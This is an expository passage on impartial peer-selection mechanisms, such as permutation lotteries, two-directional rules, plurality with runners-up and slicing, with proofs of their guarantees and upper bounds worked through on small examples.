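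With $k$ places, the guarantee compares the winners' total score with the total of the $k$ highest scores. In the six colleagues' original vote, Ben and Ana have five votes between them, so a rule that picks two people with three votes in total achieves three fifths of the highest possible total.

### Many places by lottery

The lottery of Alon and colleagues, which splits the $k$ places equally among $m$ random groups, loses votes in two ways:

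- Votes inside a group don't count. Each vote has a 1/$m$ chance of being one of these.
- Some groups contain more of the $k$ most popular members than they have places. The number in each group typically differs from $k/m$ by about $\sqrt{k/m}$, so roughly $\sqrt{km}$ popular members miss out across all the groups. That is a fraction $\sqrt{m/k}$ of them.

Using more groups reduces the first loss but increases the second. The two losses are equal when $1/m = \sqrt{m/k}$, so $m$ is the cube root of $k$. Each loss is then about $1/k^{1/3}$, which shrinks towards zero as the number of places grows, so the guarantee approaches 1.

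With 1,000 places and ten groups, the lottery loses 10 percent of the votes and about 4 percent of the most popular members, so it guarantees about 87 percent. For a small committee with eight places and two groups, the guarantee is only about 43 percent.

Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017), in *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, found a better lottery for small committees. It divides the members at random into $k$ groups and picks one winner from each with the permutation mechanism. Each candidate's count also includes all her votes from other groups. The guarantee is

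$$\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k+1}\right]\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This comes to 7/12 for two places and 62 percent for eight. It never rises above about 63 percent, because with many places around 37 percent of the groups contain none of the $k$ most popular members. In 2025, Cembrano and colleagues still described this as the best-known lottery for $k$ places, although the older one has a higher guarantee when $k$ is very large.

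### One order, two directions

A rule that doesn't use chance can offer a guarantee only if it may leave some of the $k$ places empty. Alon and colleagues described a "curious" rule that goes through the members in a fixed order until it finds someone who has named a person later in the order. It selects the person named, then repeats the process in reverse order. This always selects somebody with a vote if there is one, but the rule never compares how many votes people received, so its guarantee shrinks as the group grows.

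Bjelde and colleagues' two-directional rule compares scores. It runs the permutation mechanism forwards through a fixed order, then backwards, and selects the winner of each run. If the same person wins both runs, she is the only winner.

Suppose the six colleagues use alphabetical order. In the forward run, Ben replaces Ana as leader, and her vote then gives him a recorded score of 1. Cleo's only vote comes from Ben, the leader, so it doesn't count. Nobody after her received any votes, so Ben wins this run. In the backward run, Ben takes the lead with two votes, from Finn and Eve. Ana is considered last, and her two votes, from Dan and Cleo, are enough to replace him. The rule therefore selects Ben and Ana, the two most popular members.

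If Ana names Dan instead of Ben, Dan replaces Ben as the winner of the forward run, and Ana still wins the backward run. In general, a member's ballot cannot affect whether she wins either run, so it cannot affect whether she is among the winners.

To prove that the rule guarantees one half, take a member with the highest score, Δ. Suppose $a$ of her votes come from people before her in the order and $b$ from people after her, so $a + b = \Delta$. The winner of a run of the permutation mechanism has at least as many votes from people earlier in that run as anyone else. The forward winner therefore has at least $a$ votes from people before her, and the backward winner has at least $b$ votes from people after her.

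If the winners are two different people, their scores add up to at least Δ. If they are the same person, the two sets of votes don't overlap, so she has at least Δ votes and therefore the highest score. The two highest scores in the group add up to at most 2Δ, so the rule always achieves at least half of that sum.

No rule that selects up to two winners without using chance can guarantee them more than half the votes held by the two most popular candidates. Suppose Ana names Ben, Ben names Cleo, and Cleo names Ana, while everyone else abstains. At least one of the three loses, say Cleo. If she abstains instead, she must still lose, because her own ballot can't affect whether she wins. Ben and Cleo now have one vote each and nobody else has any, so the winners have at most one of the two votes.

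The same argument with a circle of $k+1$ people gives a limit of $(k-1)/k$ for up to $k$ winners. Bjelde and colleagues could guarantee only $1/k$, which the two-directional rule achieves by choosing at most two winners. They found no obvious way to extend the rule to a third winner, since an order has only two directions.

### Why the second place must sometimes stay empty

Three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are choosing up to two of themselves. They want a rule without chance that never leaves out the only person with any votes. If all three ballots are blank, the rule leaves somebody out, say Cleo. The following table shows what happens when she is the only person who receives votes and two winners are chosen whenever possible:

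| Who names Cleo | Winners |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Ana and Ben |
| Ana | Ana and Cleo |
| Ben | Ben and Cleo |
| Ana and Ben | Cleo alone |

In the second row, Ana keeps her place because only her own ballot has changed. Cleo must win too, which leaves no place for Ben. The third row follows in the same way.

The last row differs from the second only in Ben's ballot, so Ben must still lose. It differs from the third only in Ana's ballot, so Ana must lose as well. That leaves only Cleo, so a rule that had to choose two winners could not fill the second place. The two-directional rule produces these results if Cleo comes between Ana and Ben in the order.

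Lotteries can also do better if they are allowed to leave a place empty. Suppose a lottery must always select two of the three colleagues, and all the ballots are blank. Their chances of selection add up to 2, so at least one person, say Ana, has a chance of at least 2/3. If Ana then names both Ben and Cleo, her own chance must stay the same, which leaves at most 4/3 for the other two. The expected total score is therefore at most 4/3 out of a possible 2, so no such lottery can guarantee more than 2/3 of the best possible total. A lottery that may select fewer people can avoid this limit by giving Ana a smaller chance when nobody has any votes. Bjelde and colleagues found one for three members that guarantees 3/4.

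However, in some cases it makes two members less likely to win when they receive more votes. Bjelde and colleagues show that this behavior is necessary to reach 3/4 with three members, but they call it difficult to justify.

### Up to two winners in a random order

For larger groups, Bjelde and colleagues run the two-directional rule on a random order, which raises its guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3. If the two most popular members are Ana and Ben, and Ben comes first in the order, any other voter is equally likely to come before both, between them or after both. The forward run counts each of Ana's supporters with probability 2/3, and the backward run does the same for Ben's. If either named the other, that vote always counts. The winners' expected total is therefore at least two thirds of Ana's and Ben's combined score.

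The rule can do this badly in a large group where one person names two others and everyone else abstains. One of the two always wins, but the other wins only if the voter comes between them, which happens a third of the time. The winners' expected total is therefore 4/3 votes out of a possible 2.

No lottery with up to two winners can guarantee more than 3/4. Suppose Ana names Ben, Cleo and Dan, and everyone else abstains. Averaging a rule over all ways of renaming the members doesn't lower its guarantee, so we can assume that the three have the same chance of winning, $p$. The winners' expected total is $3p$ votes out of a possible 2, so the guarantee is at most $3p/2$. Now suppose Ben also names Ana, Cleo and Dan. Ben's votes can't affect his own chance, so it is still $p$, and by symmetry Ana's is too. Since there are at most two winners, the chances of Cleo and Dan, who have two votes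 each, add up to at most $2-2p$. The expected total is therefore at most $2p+2(2-2p)=4-2p$ votes out of a possible 4, so the guarantee is also at most $1-p/2$. The first bound is at most 3/4 when $p\le 1/2$, and the second is at most 3/4 when $p\ge 1/2$.

Now suppose Ben names Ana, Cleo and Dan. His chance is still $p$, and Ana's is also $p$, because their positions are now alike. At most $2-2p$ remains for Cleo and Dan, who have two votes each. The expected total is at most

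$$2p + 2(2-2p) = 4-2p$$

out of a possible 4, so the guarantee is also at most $1-p/2$. A larger $p$ raises the first limit and lowers the second. They meet at $p = 1/2$, where both are 3/4. Nobody has yet closed the gap between 2/3 and 3/4 for groups of every size.

### Plurality with runners-up

A group that doesn't fix the number of prizes can follow the vote count more closely. In the single-nomination model, Tamura and Ohseto's plurality with runners-up rule gives a prize to everyone with the most votes. If one person leads by exactly one vote, any runner-up who voted for the leader also wins.

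The six colleagues' original vote is such a case. Ben leads Ana by three votes to two, and Ana named Ben, so both win. If she names Dan instead, she and Ben tie at two votes each, and both still win.

Tamura gives a shorter way to describe the rule, which makes it easy to see why it is impartial. A member wins exactly when nobody would have a higher score than hers if her own vote did not count:

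| Member | Votes received | Highest rival score without the member's own vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | Wins |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | Wins |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | Loses |
| Dan | 0 | 3 | Loses |
| Eve | 0 | 2 | Loses |
| Finn | 0 | 2 | Loses |

Neither number in a member's row depends on her own vote. The most popular member always wins, because leaving out her vote can only lower her rivals' scores. Leaving out any member's vote lowers a rival's score by at most one, so every winner is within one vote of the most popular member.

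With four or more members, the rule satisfies both unanimity axioms. If everyone else names the same member, she has at least three votes and nobody else can have more than one, so she wins alone.

However, the rule can select too many winners. If the six colleagues vote in a circle, each receives one vote and all six win. Tamura proves that a rule must select at least everyone whom plurality with runners-up selects if it always selects somebody and satisfies four conditions: impartiality, monotonicity, equal treatment of candidates, and a form of anonymity under which two people swapping votes cannot change whether a third wins.

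The proof starts with votes in which everyone has a score of 1. Anonymity lets us rearrange such a vote into a circle without changing whether a given member wins. Every position in a circle is alike, so everyone must win. Monotonicity extends this to higher scores, so everyone with the highest score must always win. A runner-up who trails by one vote and has named the leader must also win. If she switched her vote to somebody with no votes, she would tie for the lead and win, and impartiality means her own vote can't affect whether she wins.

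### Fewer winners with a fixed order

A group can limit the number of winners by treating candidates unequally when they tie. Suppose it ranks members by score, breaks ties alphabetically, and selects every member who would rank first without her own ballot. If each member nominates one person, this rule never selects more than two people. When the six colleagues vote in a circle, each naming the next person in alphabetical order and Finn naming Ana, only Ana wins.

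Cembrano and colleagues extend this rule to ballots with up to $d$ names. The extended rule selects at most $d+1$ people, all within one vote of the highest score. The number is limited because the winner who ranks lowest when all the ballots count would rank first without her own. She must therefore have named everybody who ranks above her, including all the other winners, and she could name only $d$ people.

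The same idea gives a lottery for $k$ places when each member names at most one person. A member qualifies if she would be among the top $k$ with her own vote left out. The actual top $k$ all qualify. The person in place $k+1$ may also qualify, but nobody lower can, because leaving out a member's vote can move only one rival below her. Each qualifier wins with probability $k/(k+1)$, so the winners' expected vote total is at least that fraction of the highest possible total. With ten places, this is about 91 percent. If eleven people qualify, the group can draw one name, and that person misses out. If only ten qualify, it can add a blank slip to the draw, and all ten win if the blank comes out.

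### Why some winners must fall short

Allowing winners to be one vote behind is necessary because no impartial rule can always select somebody and never select anyone below the highest score. Cembrano et al. prove this with three people who vote in a circle. The argument also works for the six colleagues.

Suppose they vote in a circle, so that Ana names Ben, Ben names Cleo and so on. If Ana named Cleo instead, Cleo would be the only person with two votes, so a rule that selects only top scorers would have to reject Ana. By impartiality, it must also reject her in the circle. The same argument applies to each of the other five, so the rule must reject everybody.

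When members may name three or more people, a rule cannot always make up for lower-scoring winners by selecting more top scorers. Cembrano and colleagues show that even the median winner must sometimes be at least one vote short of the top score.

### Trading prizes for votes

If members may name as many people as they like, the fixed-order rule may select almost everybody. Cembrano and colleagues reduce the number of winners by ignoring some nominations. To select at most $k$ of $n$ members, they set

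$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{n-2}{k-1}\right\rfloor$$

and ignore each member's votes for the $r$ people immediately ahead of her in the tie-breaking order. They then apply the fixed-order rule to the remaining votes.

If two winners have the same remaining score, the one later in the order must have named the other in a vote that still counts. So they must be more than $r$ places apart, which leaves room for at most $k$ winners.

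Each member loses at most $r$ votes, and the fixed-order rule can cost one more, so every winner is within $r+1$ votes of the highest score. For a group of 100, the trade-off looks like this:

| Most winners allowed | Largest possible shortfall in votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99 |
| 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because nobody can have more than 99 votes. Cembrano and colleagues don't know whether a better trade-off is possible. The only general limit they prove is that the shortfall cannot be zero.

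A cap on winners can also produce results that look unfair. Suppose each of six colleagues votes for all the others, and the rule may select at most five. At least one person loses, say Finn. If Finn hands in a blank ballot instead, he must still lose, because an impartial rule doesn't let his own ballot affect whether he wins, even though he now has five votes and everyone else has four.

### Weighted votes

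Reviewers often give scores instead of simple nominations. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2024) gives the first guarantee for deterministic rules when votes can have any weight. Its method puts each member on two small panels of candidates and selects the top scorer on each panel.

For nine members and up to six winners, the members can be arranged in a three-by-three grid. Each row and each column is a panel, so everyone is on two panels and never faces the same rival twice. For the row panels, the rule counts only the votes a candidate receives from outside her row. For the column panels, it counts only those from the other two people in her row. Every vote therefore counts exactly once, and never on a panel where the voter is a candidate.

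This guarantees a third of the highest possible total. For any member, the winner of her row has at least as much counted support as she has from outside the row, and the winner of her column has at least as much as she has from inside the row. The two winning scores therefore add up to at least her total score.

Any three members who share no row or column have three different panels, so the winners' combined score is at least as high as theirs. The nine seats divide into three such sets. The six most popular members are spread over these sets, so in at least one set, the members who belong to the top six have at least a third of all six members' combined score.

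In general, an even number of places $k$ gives a guarantee of $1/\lceil 2n/k\rceil$, provided $k$ is at least $2\sqrt{n}$. For 100 members, this is 1/10 with 20 places, 1/4 with 50 and 1/3 with 68. The two-directional rule guarantees only 1/50 with 50 places, even for unweighted votes. But the lowest known upper limit for that case is 98 percent, so rules with much better guarantees may exist. Cembrano and colleagues concede that their guarantee could be hard to advertise to voters, but their worst case for nine members is unusual, with only three of the 72 possible votes cast.

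They also adapt the method to assign members to several different jobs, which halves the guarantee.

### Budgets and quotas

A selection can be limited by something other than the number of winners. Researchers who share a telescope have a fixed number of hours to divide among proposals of different lengths, and a committee may have room for only two people from each department. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) studies such limits in cases where every subset of a permitted set of winners is also permitted.

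The two-group lottery still guarantees 1/4 under any such limit, even with weighted votes. The proof for a single prize also works here because the members of the best permitted set who become candidates also form a permitted set, so the rule can always select them or a set with more counted support.

Better guarantees are possible for particular limits:

| Limit on the winners | Ballots | Guarantee | Best-known upper limit |
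|---|---|---|---|
| Any of this kind | Any number of weighted votes | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Budget | One weighted vote | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Matroid | One weighted vote | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Graphic matroid | Any number of unweighted votes | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Matroids are a family of limits on which candidates can win together, including department quotas and the requirement that each winner fill a different post that suits her. The rule for matroids finds everyone who would be in the best permitted set if her own vote were not counted, and gives each a 1/2 chance of winning. Cembrano and colleagues prove that a lottery over permitted sets can always produce these chances. In a graphic matroid, each candidate is a link between two points in a network, and the winning links must not form a closed loop.

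The budget rule ranks proposals by votes per hour and goes down the list until the next one would exceed the budget. It includes that proposal and any others that would be included if their own authors' votes weren't counted. Together these proposals may exceed the budget, but they can always be split into three bundles that each fit within it. The lowest-ranked proposal goes in one, the proposal its author voted for goes in another, and the rest go in the third. The rule then picks one bundle at random.

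If every proposal is small compared with the budget, the group doesn't need a lottery. Suppose there are 100 hours available, no proposal needs more than five, and each researcher votes for at most one other. One rule is to plan a list that fills only 95 hours, then select every proposal that would make the list if its author's vote were ignored. The remaining five hours are enough for any extra proposals this adds. This guarantees 90 percent of the highest possible vote total. If each researcher can cast up to three votes, the rule must reserve 15 hours, and the guarantee falls to 80 percent. But if a single proposal can use the whole budget, the group may in effect be choosing one winner, and no rule without a lottery can guarantee any positive fraction of the highest total.

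## When every member names exactly one other

If members may abstain, no lottery for a single prize can guarantee more than half of the highest score. When every member must name exactly one other, the best known lottery guarantees about 66.9 percent, and no lottery can guarantee more than about 72.4 percent across all group sizes.

### What changes when nobody can abstain

In the proof of the one-half limit, Ben withdraws his vote for Ana, which leaves him the only member with votes. In the single-nomination model, he can only move his vote to someone else.

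Suppose there are four members. Ana and Ben name each other, Cleo names Ana, and Dan names Ben. Ana's and Ben's positions are alike, so a symmetric rule gives each of them a chance of at most 1/2. If Ben now names Dan, Ben alone has two votes, and his chance is still at most 1/2. When he loses, the winner can have one vote, so the expected score can be as high as 1.5 out of 2, and the limit rises to 3/4.

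Four members can reach this limit by drawing one ballot at random and choosing the member it names. Cembrano and colleagues show that this method, called uniform random dictatorship, guarantees 1/2 + 1/*n* of the highest score for groups of up to five. That is 3/4 for four members and 5/6 for three, and Fischer and Klimm give 5/6 as the upper limit for groups of three.

The permutation mechanism, which takes members in random order and counts only the votes of those who can no longer win, also improves. If we start with any member and keep moving to the person each one names, we eventually return to someone we have already met, so the votes always contain a circle. In any order, at least one vote in that circle goes from an earlier member to a later one. The winner always has at least as many votes as anyone receives from earlier members, and therefore has at least one.

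If the highest score is 1, everyone has one vote and any choice is optimal. If it is 2, both of the favourite's supporters come before her with probability 1/3, and the winner then has two votes. Otherwise the winner has at least one vote. The expected score is therefore at least 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, which is two thirds of the highest score.

### The new hard case

Suppose Ana names Ben, Ben names Cleo, Cleo names Dan, Dan names Eve, and Eve names Ana. Finn also names Ana, so she has two votes, Finn has none, and everyone else has one. If the circle included thousands of people, Ana would still have two votes and everyone else in it would have one.

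Fischer and Klimm use this vote to show that the permutation mechanism cannot guarantee more than 2/3. Ana wins if both her supporters come before her. Otherwise her recorded score is at most 1, and one of the many members after her will almost certainly match it with a vote from an earlier member. The newcomer wins ties, so Ana loses the lead. She wins only about a third of the time, and otherwise the winner has one vote.

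### From 7/12 to 2/3

Fischer and Klimm could not at first prove that the mechanism always achieves at least 2/3. They fixed everyone's place in the order except the favourite's, then let an imaginary opponent choose $a$, the most votes that any rival has from earlier members. A high $a$ makes it harder for the favourite to win but also guarantees that the winner has at least $a$ votes.

Suppose the favourite has two supporters, at fractions $x$ and $y$ of the way through a long order, with $x$ smaller than $y$. If $a = 0$, she wins whenever she comes after the first supporter, so the winner's expected score is at least $2(1-x)$. If $a = 1$, she wins whenever she comes after both, and otherwise the winner has at least one vote, so the expected score is at least $2-y$. The opponent picks the value of $a$ that gives the smaller bound. Averaged over all positions of the two supporters, the smaller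 bound is 7/6 votes, or 7/12 of the highest score.

The same method gives at least as good a fraction when the favourite has more supporters, so the 7/12 guarantee holds for every vote without abstentions. Bousquet and colleagues reported it as the best known in 2014. Fischer and Klimm raised it to 67/108, about 62 percent, in their 2015 journal version. They used the circle argument when the highest score is 2, so the opponent's calculation had to cover only scores of 3 or more.

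This method is too pessimistic because it lets the opponent choose a new $a$ for every order, while the ballots in a real vote don't change with the order. Cembrano and colleagues instead make the opponent choose a single set of probabilities, which applies to all orders, for how likely the rivals are to reach each number of early votes.

The number of supporters who come before the favourite is equally likely to be anything from 0 to Δ. Suppose the opponent raises the rivals' best count from $i-1$ to $i$. If exactly $i$ supporters come before the favourite, she is no longer certain to win, and the guaranteed score falls from Δ to $i$. But in each of the $i$ cases where fewer supporters come before her, the guaranteed score rises by one vote. Over the Δ + 1 equally likely cases, the total changes by

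$$-(\Delta-i)+i = -(\Delta-2i).$$

The opponent therefore gains only while $i$ is below half of Δ. The worst rivals are those with about half as many votes as the favourite. Adding up the losses gives a guarantee of

$$\frac{3\Delta+2}{4\Delta+4}$$

when Δ is even. An odd score of three or more has the same guarantee as the even number just below it.

| Highest score Δ | Guaranteed share of Δ |
|---|---|
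| 1 | 100% |
| 2 or 3 | 66.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 70% |
| 10 or 11 | 72.7% |
| Very large | Close to 75% |

This calculation fails if rivals do well mainly in the orders where the favourite also does well, because they could then take the prize from her without raising the winner's score in the other orders.

Cembrano and colleagues rule this out by swapping two people. They start with an order in which $i$ supporters come before the favourite and some rival has at least $i$ early votes. They then swap the favourite with one of those supporters, so that fewer supporters come before her. Moving the supporter later cannot take an early vote from the rival, because the supporter's only vote went to the favourite. If the supporter is the rival, a later place can only give her more early votes. Rivals are therefore at least as likely to reach $i$ when the favourite has fewer early votes.

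The swap can fail if a supporter names both the favourite and the rival, so the proof of 2/3 doesn't cover groups whose members must name at least one person but may name several. Fischer and Klimm's bound of 67/108 applies to those groups.

Better analysis of the permutation mechanism cannot improve the figures in the table. If the favourite has four votes and a great many rivals have two each, she wins only if at least three of her supporters come before her, which happens with probability 2/5. The expected score is therefore close to 4 × 2/5 + 2 × 3/5 = 2.8, or 70 percent of the favourite's four votes.

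### A slightly better lottery

The permutation mechanism is the best possible lottery when members may name any number of people, but Cembrano and colleagues found a better one for single nominations. They first showed that the permutation mechanism falls below 31/45, or about 69 percent, only if one member has two or three votes and nobody else has more than one. Mixing in a second lottery that does well in those cases can therefore raise the overall guarantee.

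For groups of up to five, the combined mechanism draws one ballot, which guarantees at least 70 percent. For larger groups, it uses the permutation mechanism with probability 825/1049, or about 79 percent, and the second lottery otherwise.

The second lottery adapts plurality with runners-up, which selects everybody who would have the highest score if her own vote did not count. It has three parts:

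1. **Half chances.** A random order settles ties. The member who ranks first wins with probability 1/2, and so does a runner-up who would rank first without her own vote. This turns a rule with several winners into a lottery for one prize, but a clear leader wins only half the time, and often nobody wins.
2. **A bonus for a clear lead.** The leader's chance rises to 3/4 if she would be at least two votes ahead of everyone else without her own vote. This helps when one member has three votes and nobody else has more than one.
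3. **A random default.** Before the count, the group draws a default winner and ignores her vote. If the lottery selects nobody, she wins. Members have one vote each on average, so this is usually better than leaving the prize unawarded.

Even with the bonus, the chances of a leader and a runner-up add up to no more than 1. If the leader's chance is 3/4, the runner-up can qualify only if she trails by one vote and the random order favours her. The order favours her half the time, and she then has a 1/2 chance of being chosen, so her overall chance is 1/4.

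On the long circle, Ana wins this lottery about half the time. Otherwise the default wins, usually with one vote, so the expected score is about 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1.33 under the permutation mechanism. The advantage is smaller in a small group because the ignored vote is more likely to be one of Ana's two. With only the six colleagues in this pattern, the expected score is 1.375.

The second lottery is slightly worse on the six colleagues' original vote. Ben wins half the time and Ana a third of the time, but each of the other four, including the three with no votes, has a 1 in 24 chance. The expected score is 2.2, compared with 2.3 under the permutation mechanism.

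The guarantees for groups of six or more show why the mixture uses the second lottery only about a fifth of the time:

| Votes | Permutation mechanism | Second lottery | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score 2 | 66.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Highest score 3, nobody else above 1 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Highest score 3, somebody else with at least 2 | 68.9% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Highest score 4 or more | At least 70% | More than 50% | At least 67.9% |

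The two lowest figures for the mixture are both exactly 2105/3147. Using the second lottery more often would raise the guarantee in the first row but lower it in the third.

The improvement over 2/3 is only 7/3147, or about 0.2 percentage points. When the favourite has three votes, that is less than a hundredth of a vote, so a committee has little reason to adopt a more complicated rule. But any improvement proves that the permutation mechanism is not the best possible lottery for single nominations.

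### Seven members and the upper limit

Cembrano and colleagues also proved that no impartial lottery can guarantee more than 76/105 of the highest score in groups of every size. The limit comes from groups of seven. Suppose Gail joins the six colleagues, and consider three ways they might vote:

| Voter | Names in vote 1 | Names in vote 2 | Names in vote 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben |
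| Ben | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Cleo | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| Dan | Cleo | Ben | Cleo |
| Eve | Dan | Dan | Ben |
| Finn | Eve | Eve | Eve |
| Gail | Finn | Finn | Finn |

In each vote, Ana and Ben name each other, and chains of votes lead to one or both of them. As in the earlier proofs, we can assume the rule is symmetric.

If Ana named Gail instead of Ben in vote 1, all seven members would form a circle and each would have a chance of 1/7, so Ana's chance in vote 1 is also 1/7. If Cleo named Gail instead of Ben, Cleo would be in a circle of five, so her chance is at most 1/5. The other five members' chances in vote 1 must therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/7 − 1/5 = 23/35.

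Because the rule is impartial, these five chances also fix some of the chances in the other votes. For example, Ben in vote 1 and Ana in vote 2 are in identical positions if we ignore their own ballots, with one chain of five voters and another of one leading to each of them. Ana's chance in vote 2 must therefore equal Ben's in vote 1. In the same way, Cleo and Dan in vote 2 have the same chances as Gail and Dan in vote 1, and Cleo and Eve in vote 3 have the same chances as Finn and Eve in vote 1.

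Let $x$ be Ben's chance in vote 2 and $y$ his chance in vote 3. Ana's chance in vote 3 is also $x$, by the same kind of comparison. The chances in each vote add up to 1, so those in votes 2 and 3 together add up to 2. They include $x$ twice, $y$ once and all five chances from vote 1, so

$$2x+y \le 2-\frac{23}{35}=\frac{47}{35}.$$

At least one of $x$ and $y$ is therefore at most 47/105. In that vote, let Ben name Gail instead of Ana. His chance stays the same, but now he has two votes and nobody else has more than one. The expected score is at most 1 + 47/105, which is 76/105 of the highest score, 2.

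Fischer and Klimm had earlier given upper limits for single nominations without proof, the lowest being 35/48 for six members. They described these limits as exact for groups of up to nine, but the lower limit for seven shows that this was wrong.

### The remaining gap

The main bounds for single nominations developed as follows:

| Year | Bound | What it showed | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
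| 2013 | At least 7/12 (0.583) | Permutation mechanism, by Fischer and Klimm | General guarantee of 1/2 |
| 2013 | At most 3/4 (0.750) | Limit for any lottery, by Fischer and Klimm | No earlier limit below 1 |
| 2015 | At least 67/108 (0.620) | Permutation mechanism, by Fischer and Klimm | 7/12 |
| 2015 | At most 35/48 (0.729) | Limit for any lottery, by Fischer and Klimm | 3/4 |
| 2023 | At least 2/3 (0.667) | Exact guarantee of the permutation mechanism, by Cembrano and colleagues | 67/108 |
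| 2023 | At least 2105/3147 (0.669) | Combined mechanism, by Cembrano and colleagues | 2/3 as the best known guarantee |
| 2023 | At most 76/105 (0.724) | Limit for any lottery, by Cembrano and colleagues | 35/48 |

Cembrano and colleagues kept the limit of 76/105 in the version they published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025, and again reported a guarantee above 2/3. No one appears to have improved either bound since.

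A rule designed only for large groups might do much better. For *n* members, where *n* is at least six, the upper limit is

$$\frac{3n^3-19n^2+30n-4}{4n(n-2)(n-4)}.$$

It is lowest at seven members, then rises to 73.8 percent for 20 and 74.8 percent for 100, and approaches 75 percent as the group grows. The proof for seven members gets below 75 percent partly because Ana must have a chance of 1/7 in vote 1, although she has only one vote and Ben has two. In a group of 100, that chance is only 1/100, so it constrains the rule much less.

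A guarantee close to 3/4 in large groups may therefore still be possible, but nobody has found a rule that achieves it. The permutation mechanism cannot, because it gets only about two thirds on the long circle, however large the group is. Cembrano and colleagues expect that settling the question will take new ideas.

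## Guarantees for popular winners, and guarantees in votes

The limits on impartial lotteries come from contests in which hardly anyone gets a vote. The proof that no lottery can guarantee more than half of the highest score uses a contest in which one member votes for Ben and everybody else abstains. Bousquet and colleagues object that in a large group the most popular member would normally have far more support. They prove that when she has that much support, one lottery can come close to her full score. Measuring the loss in votes instead of as a ratio also answers this objection.

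### The permutation mechanism with a popular favourite

The permutation mechanism guarantees close to three quarters of the most popular member's score if she has enough votes, even when members may abstain or name several people.

To see why, first run the mechanism without her. Suppose the winner has $a\Delta$ votes from people earlier in the random order, where $a$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Now put the favourite back at a random place. If she has many supporters, they will be spread fairly evenly through the order, so more than $a\Delta$ of them come before her unless her place is in roughly the first fraction $a$ of the order. She therefore wins with probability of about $1-a$. If she doesn't win, the winner still has at least $a\Delta$ votes. The expected share of her score is at least about

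$$(1-a)\cdot 1 + a\cdot a = 1-a+a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4.

More votes for the favourite cannot raise this figure. As with single nominations, the hardest case is a huge number of rivals, each with about half her votes. She then wins only about half the time, and otherwise the winner has about half her votes.

Fischer and Klimm give a simpler proof, which also covers the version of the mechanism that processes members in groups. With ten groups, the guarantee rises from 45 percent to nearly 70 percent as the favourite becomes more popular. Their proof needs 800,000 votes to establish even 63 percent, but the permutation mechanism's exact guarantees for single nominations show that the improvement can come with far fewer votes.

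### The slicing mechanism

The permutation mechanism doesn't count the votes of supporters who come after the favourite in the order. An order from least to most popular would put most of her supporters before her, unless they were about as popular as she is. But officials can't know who is popular without looking at votes, and they can't use the votes of people who may still win.

Bousquet and colleagues solve this with a random sample of members who give up their chance of winning. Their slicing mechanism is easiest to follow if every ballot starts in a sealed envelope, and anyone whose envelope officials open is out of the running. With a 10 percent sample, it works like this:

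1. **Sample.** Each member has a 10 percent chance of joining the sample. Officials open the sample's ballots.
2. **Estimate.** For everyone else, officials count the votes from the sample and multiply by ten.
3. **Slice.** They sort these members into 100 slices by estimated score. Each slice covers a range equal to 1 percent of the highest estimate.
4. **Elect.** The member with the most votes from the sample becomes the leader. Officials then go through the slices, starting with the least popular:
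   - They open each ballot in the slice, apart from the leader's, with a 90 percent chance.
   - They set aside the member who now has the most opened votes among those whose own ballots are still sealed.
   - They open all the other ballots in the slice, and the old leader's too unless she is the one set aside.
   - They compare everyone whose ballot is still sealed, including people in later slices. The member with the most opened votes becomes the new leader. If she isn't the person they set aside, they open that person's ballot.

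The leader after the last slice wins.

The mechanism is impartial because officials open a ballot only when the person who cast it can no longer win. Estimates from the sample alone determine the order, so a candidate cannot use her vote to move herself or a rival to a different slice.

Officials hold back the random 10 percent because some of the favourite's supporters may be about as popular as she is. If nearly all her supporters are in lower slices, officials will have opened their ballots by the time they reach her slice, so the leader must have at least about as many votes as she does. If many of her supporters share her slice, opening the whole slice would eliminate all of these strong candidates. By holding a few back at random, officials will almost certainly keep at least one, and most of the votes for that person will come from ballots already opened. The winner then has nearly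 as many votes as the favourite, but may be one of the favourite's supporters.

Bousquet and colleagues prove that if the sample contains a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the members, the winner's expected score is at least $(1-8\varepsilon)\Delta$ when Δ is large enough. A smaller sample therefore guarantees a larger fraction of Δ, and the group can bring that fraction as close to 1 as it likes. They also explain how to adapt the mechanism to choose a fixed number of winners.

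### How popular is popular enough?

A small sample also gives poor estimates unless candidates have many votes. With a 10 percent sample, the estimate is typically off by about 3 percent for someone with 10,000 votes and about 30 percent for someone with 100. Among the six colleagues, Ben has three votes, and there is a 73 percent chance that the sample includes none of his supporters. His estimated score is then zero, the same as Eve's, and the order of the slices gives no information about who is popular.

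The proof needs much better estimates than these. It requires errors no larger than a quarter of the width of a slice, which for a 10 percent sample is a quarter of 1 percent. As a result, the number of votes the favourite needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^8$. The constants in the proof work out at

$$\Delta \ge \frac{36{,}864}{\varepsilon^8}.$$

A guarantee of 90 percent of the highest score requires a sample of one member in 80 and a favourite with about 6 × 10¹⁹ votes. Even a guarantee barely above zero requires more than 600 billion votes, so the proof provides no guarantee for any human electorate.

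Bousquet and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number of votes that would work, and the mechanism may do well with far fewer. The theorem still matters in principle because it shows that an impartial lottery need not give up a fixed fraction of the highest score when the favourite is popular enough.

### Counting the loss in votes

A ratio rates the first two of these results as equally bad, while a count of votes does the same for the last two:

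| Winner's votes | Favourite's votes | Share of highest score | Votes short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

Many groups would consider the third result a much closer contest than the second, so an additive guarantee isn't better than a ratio for every purpose.

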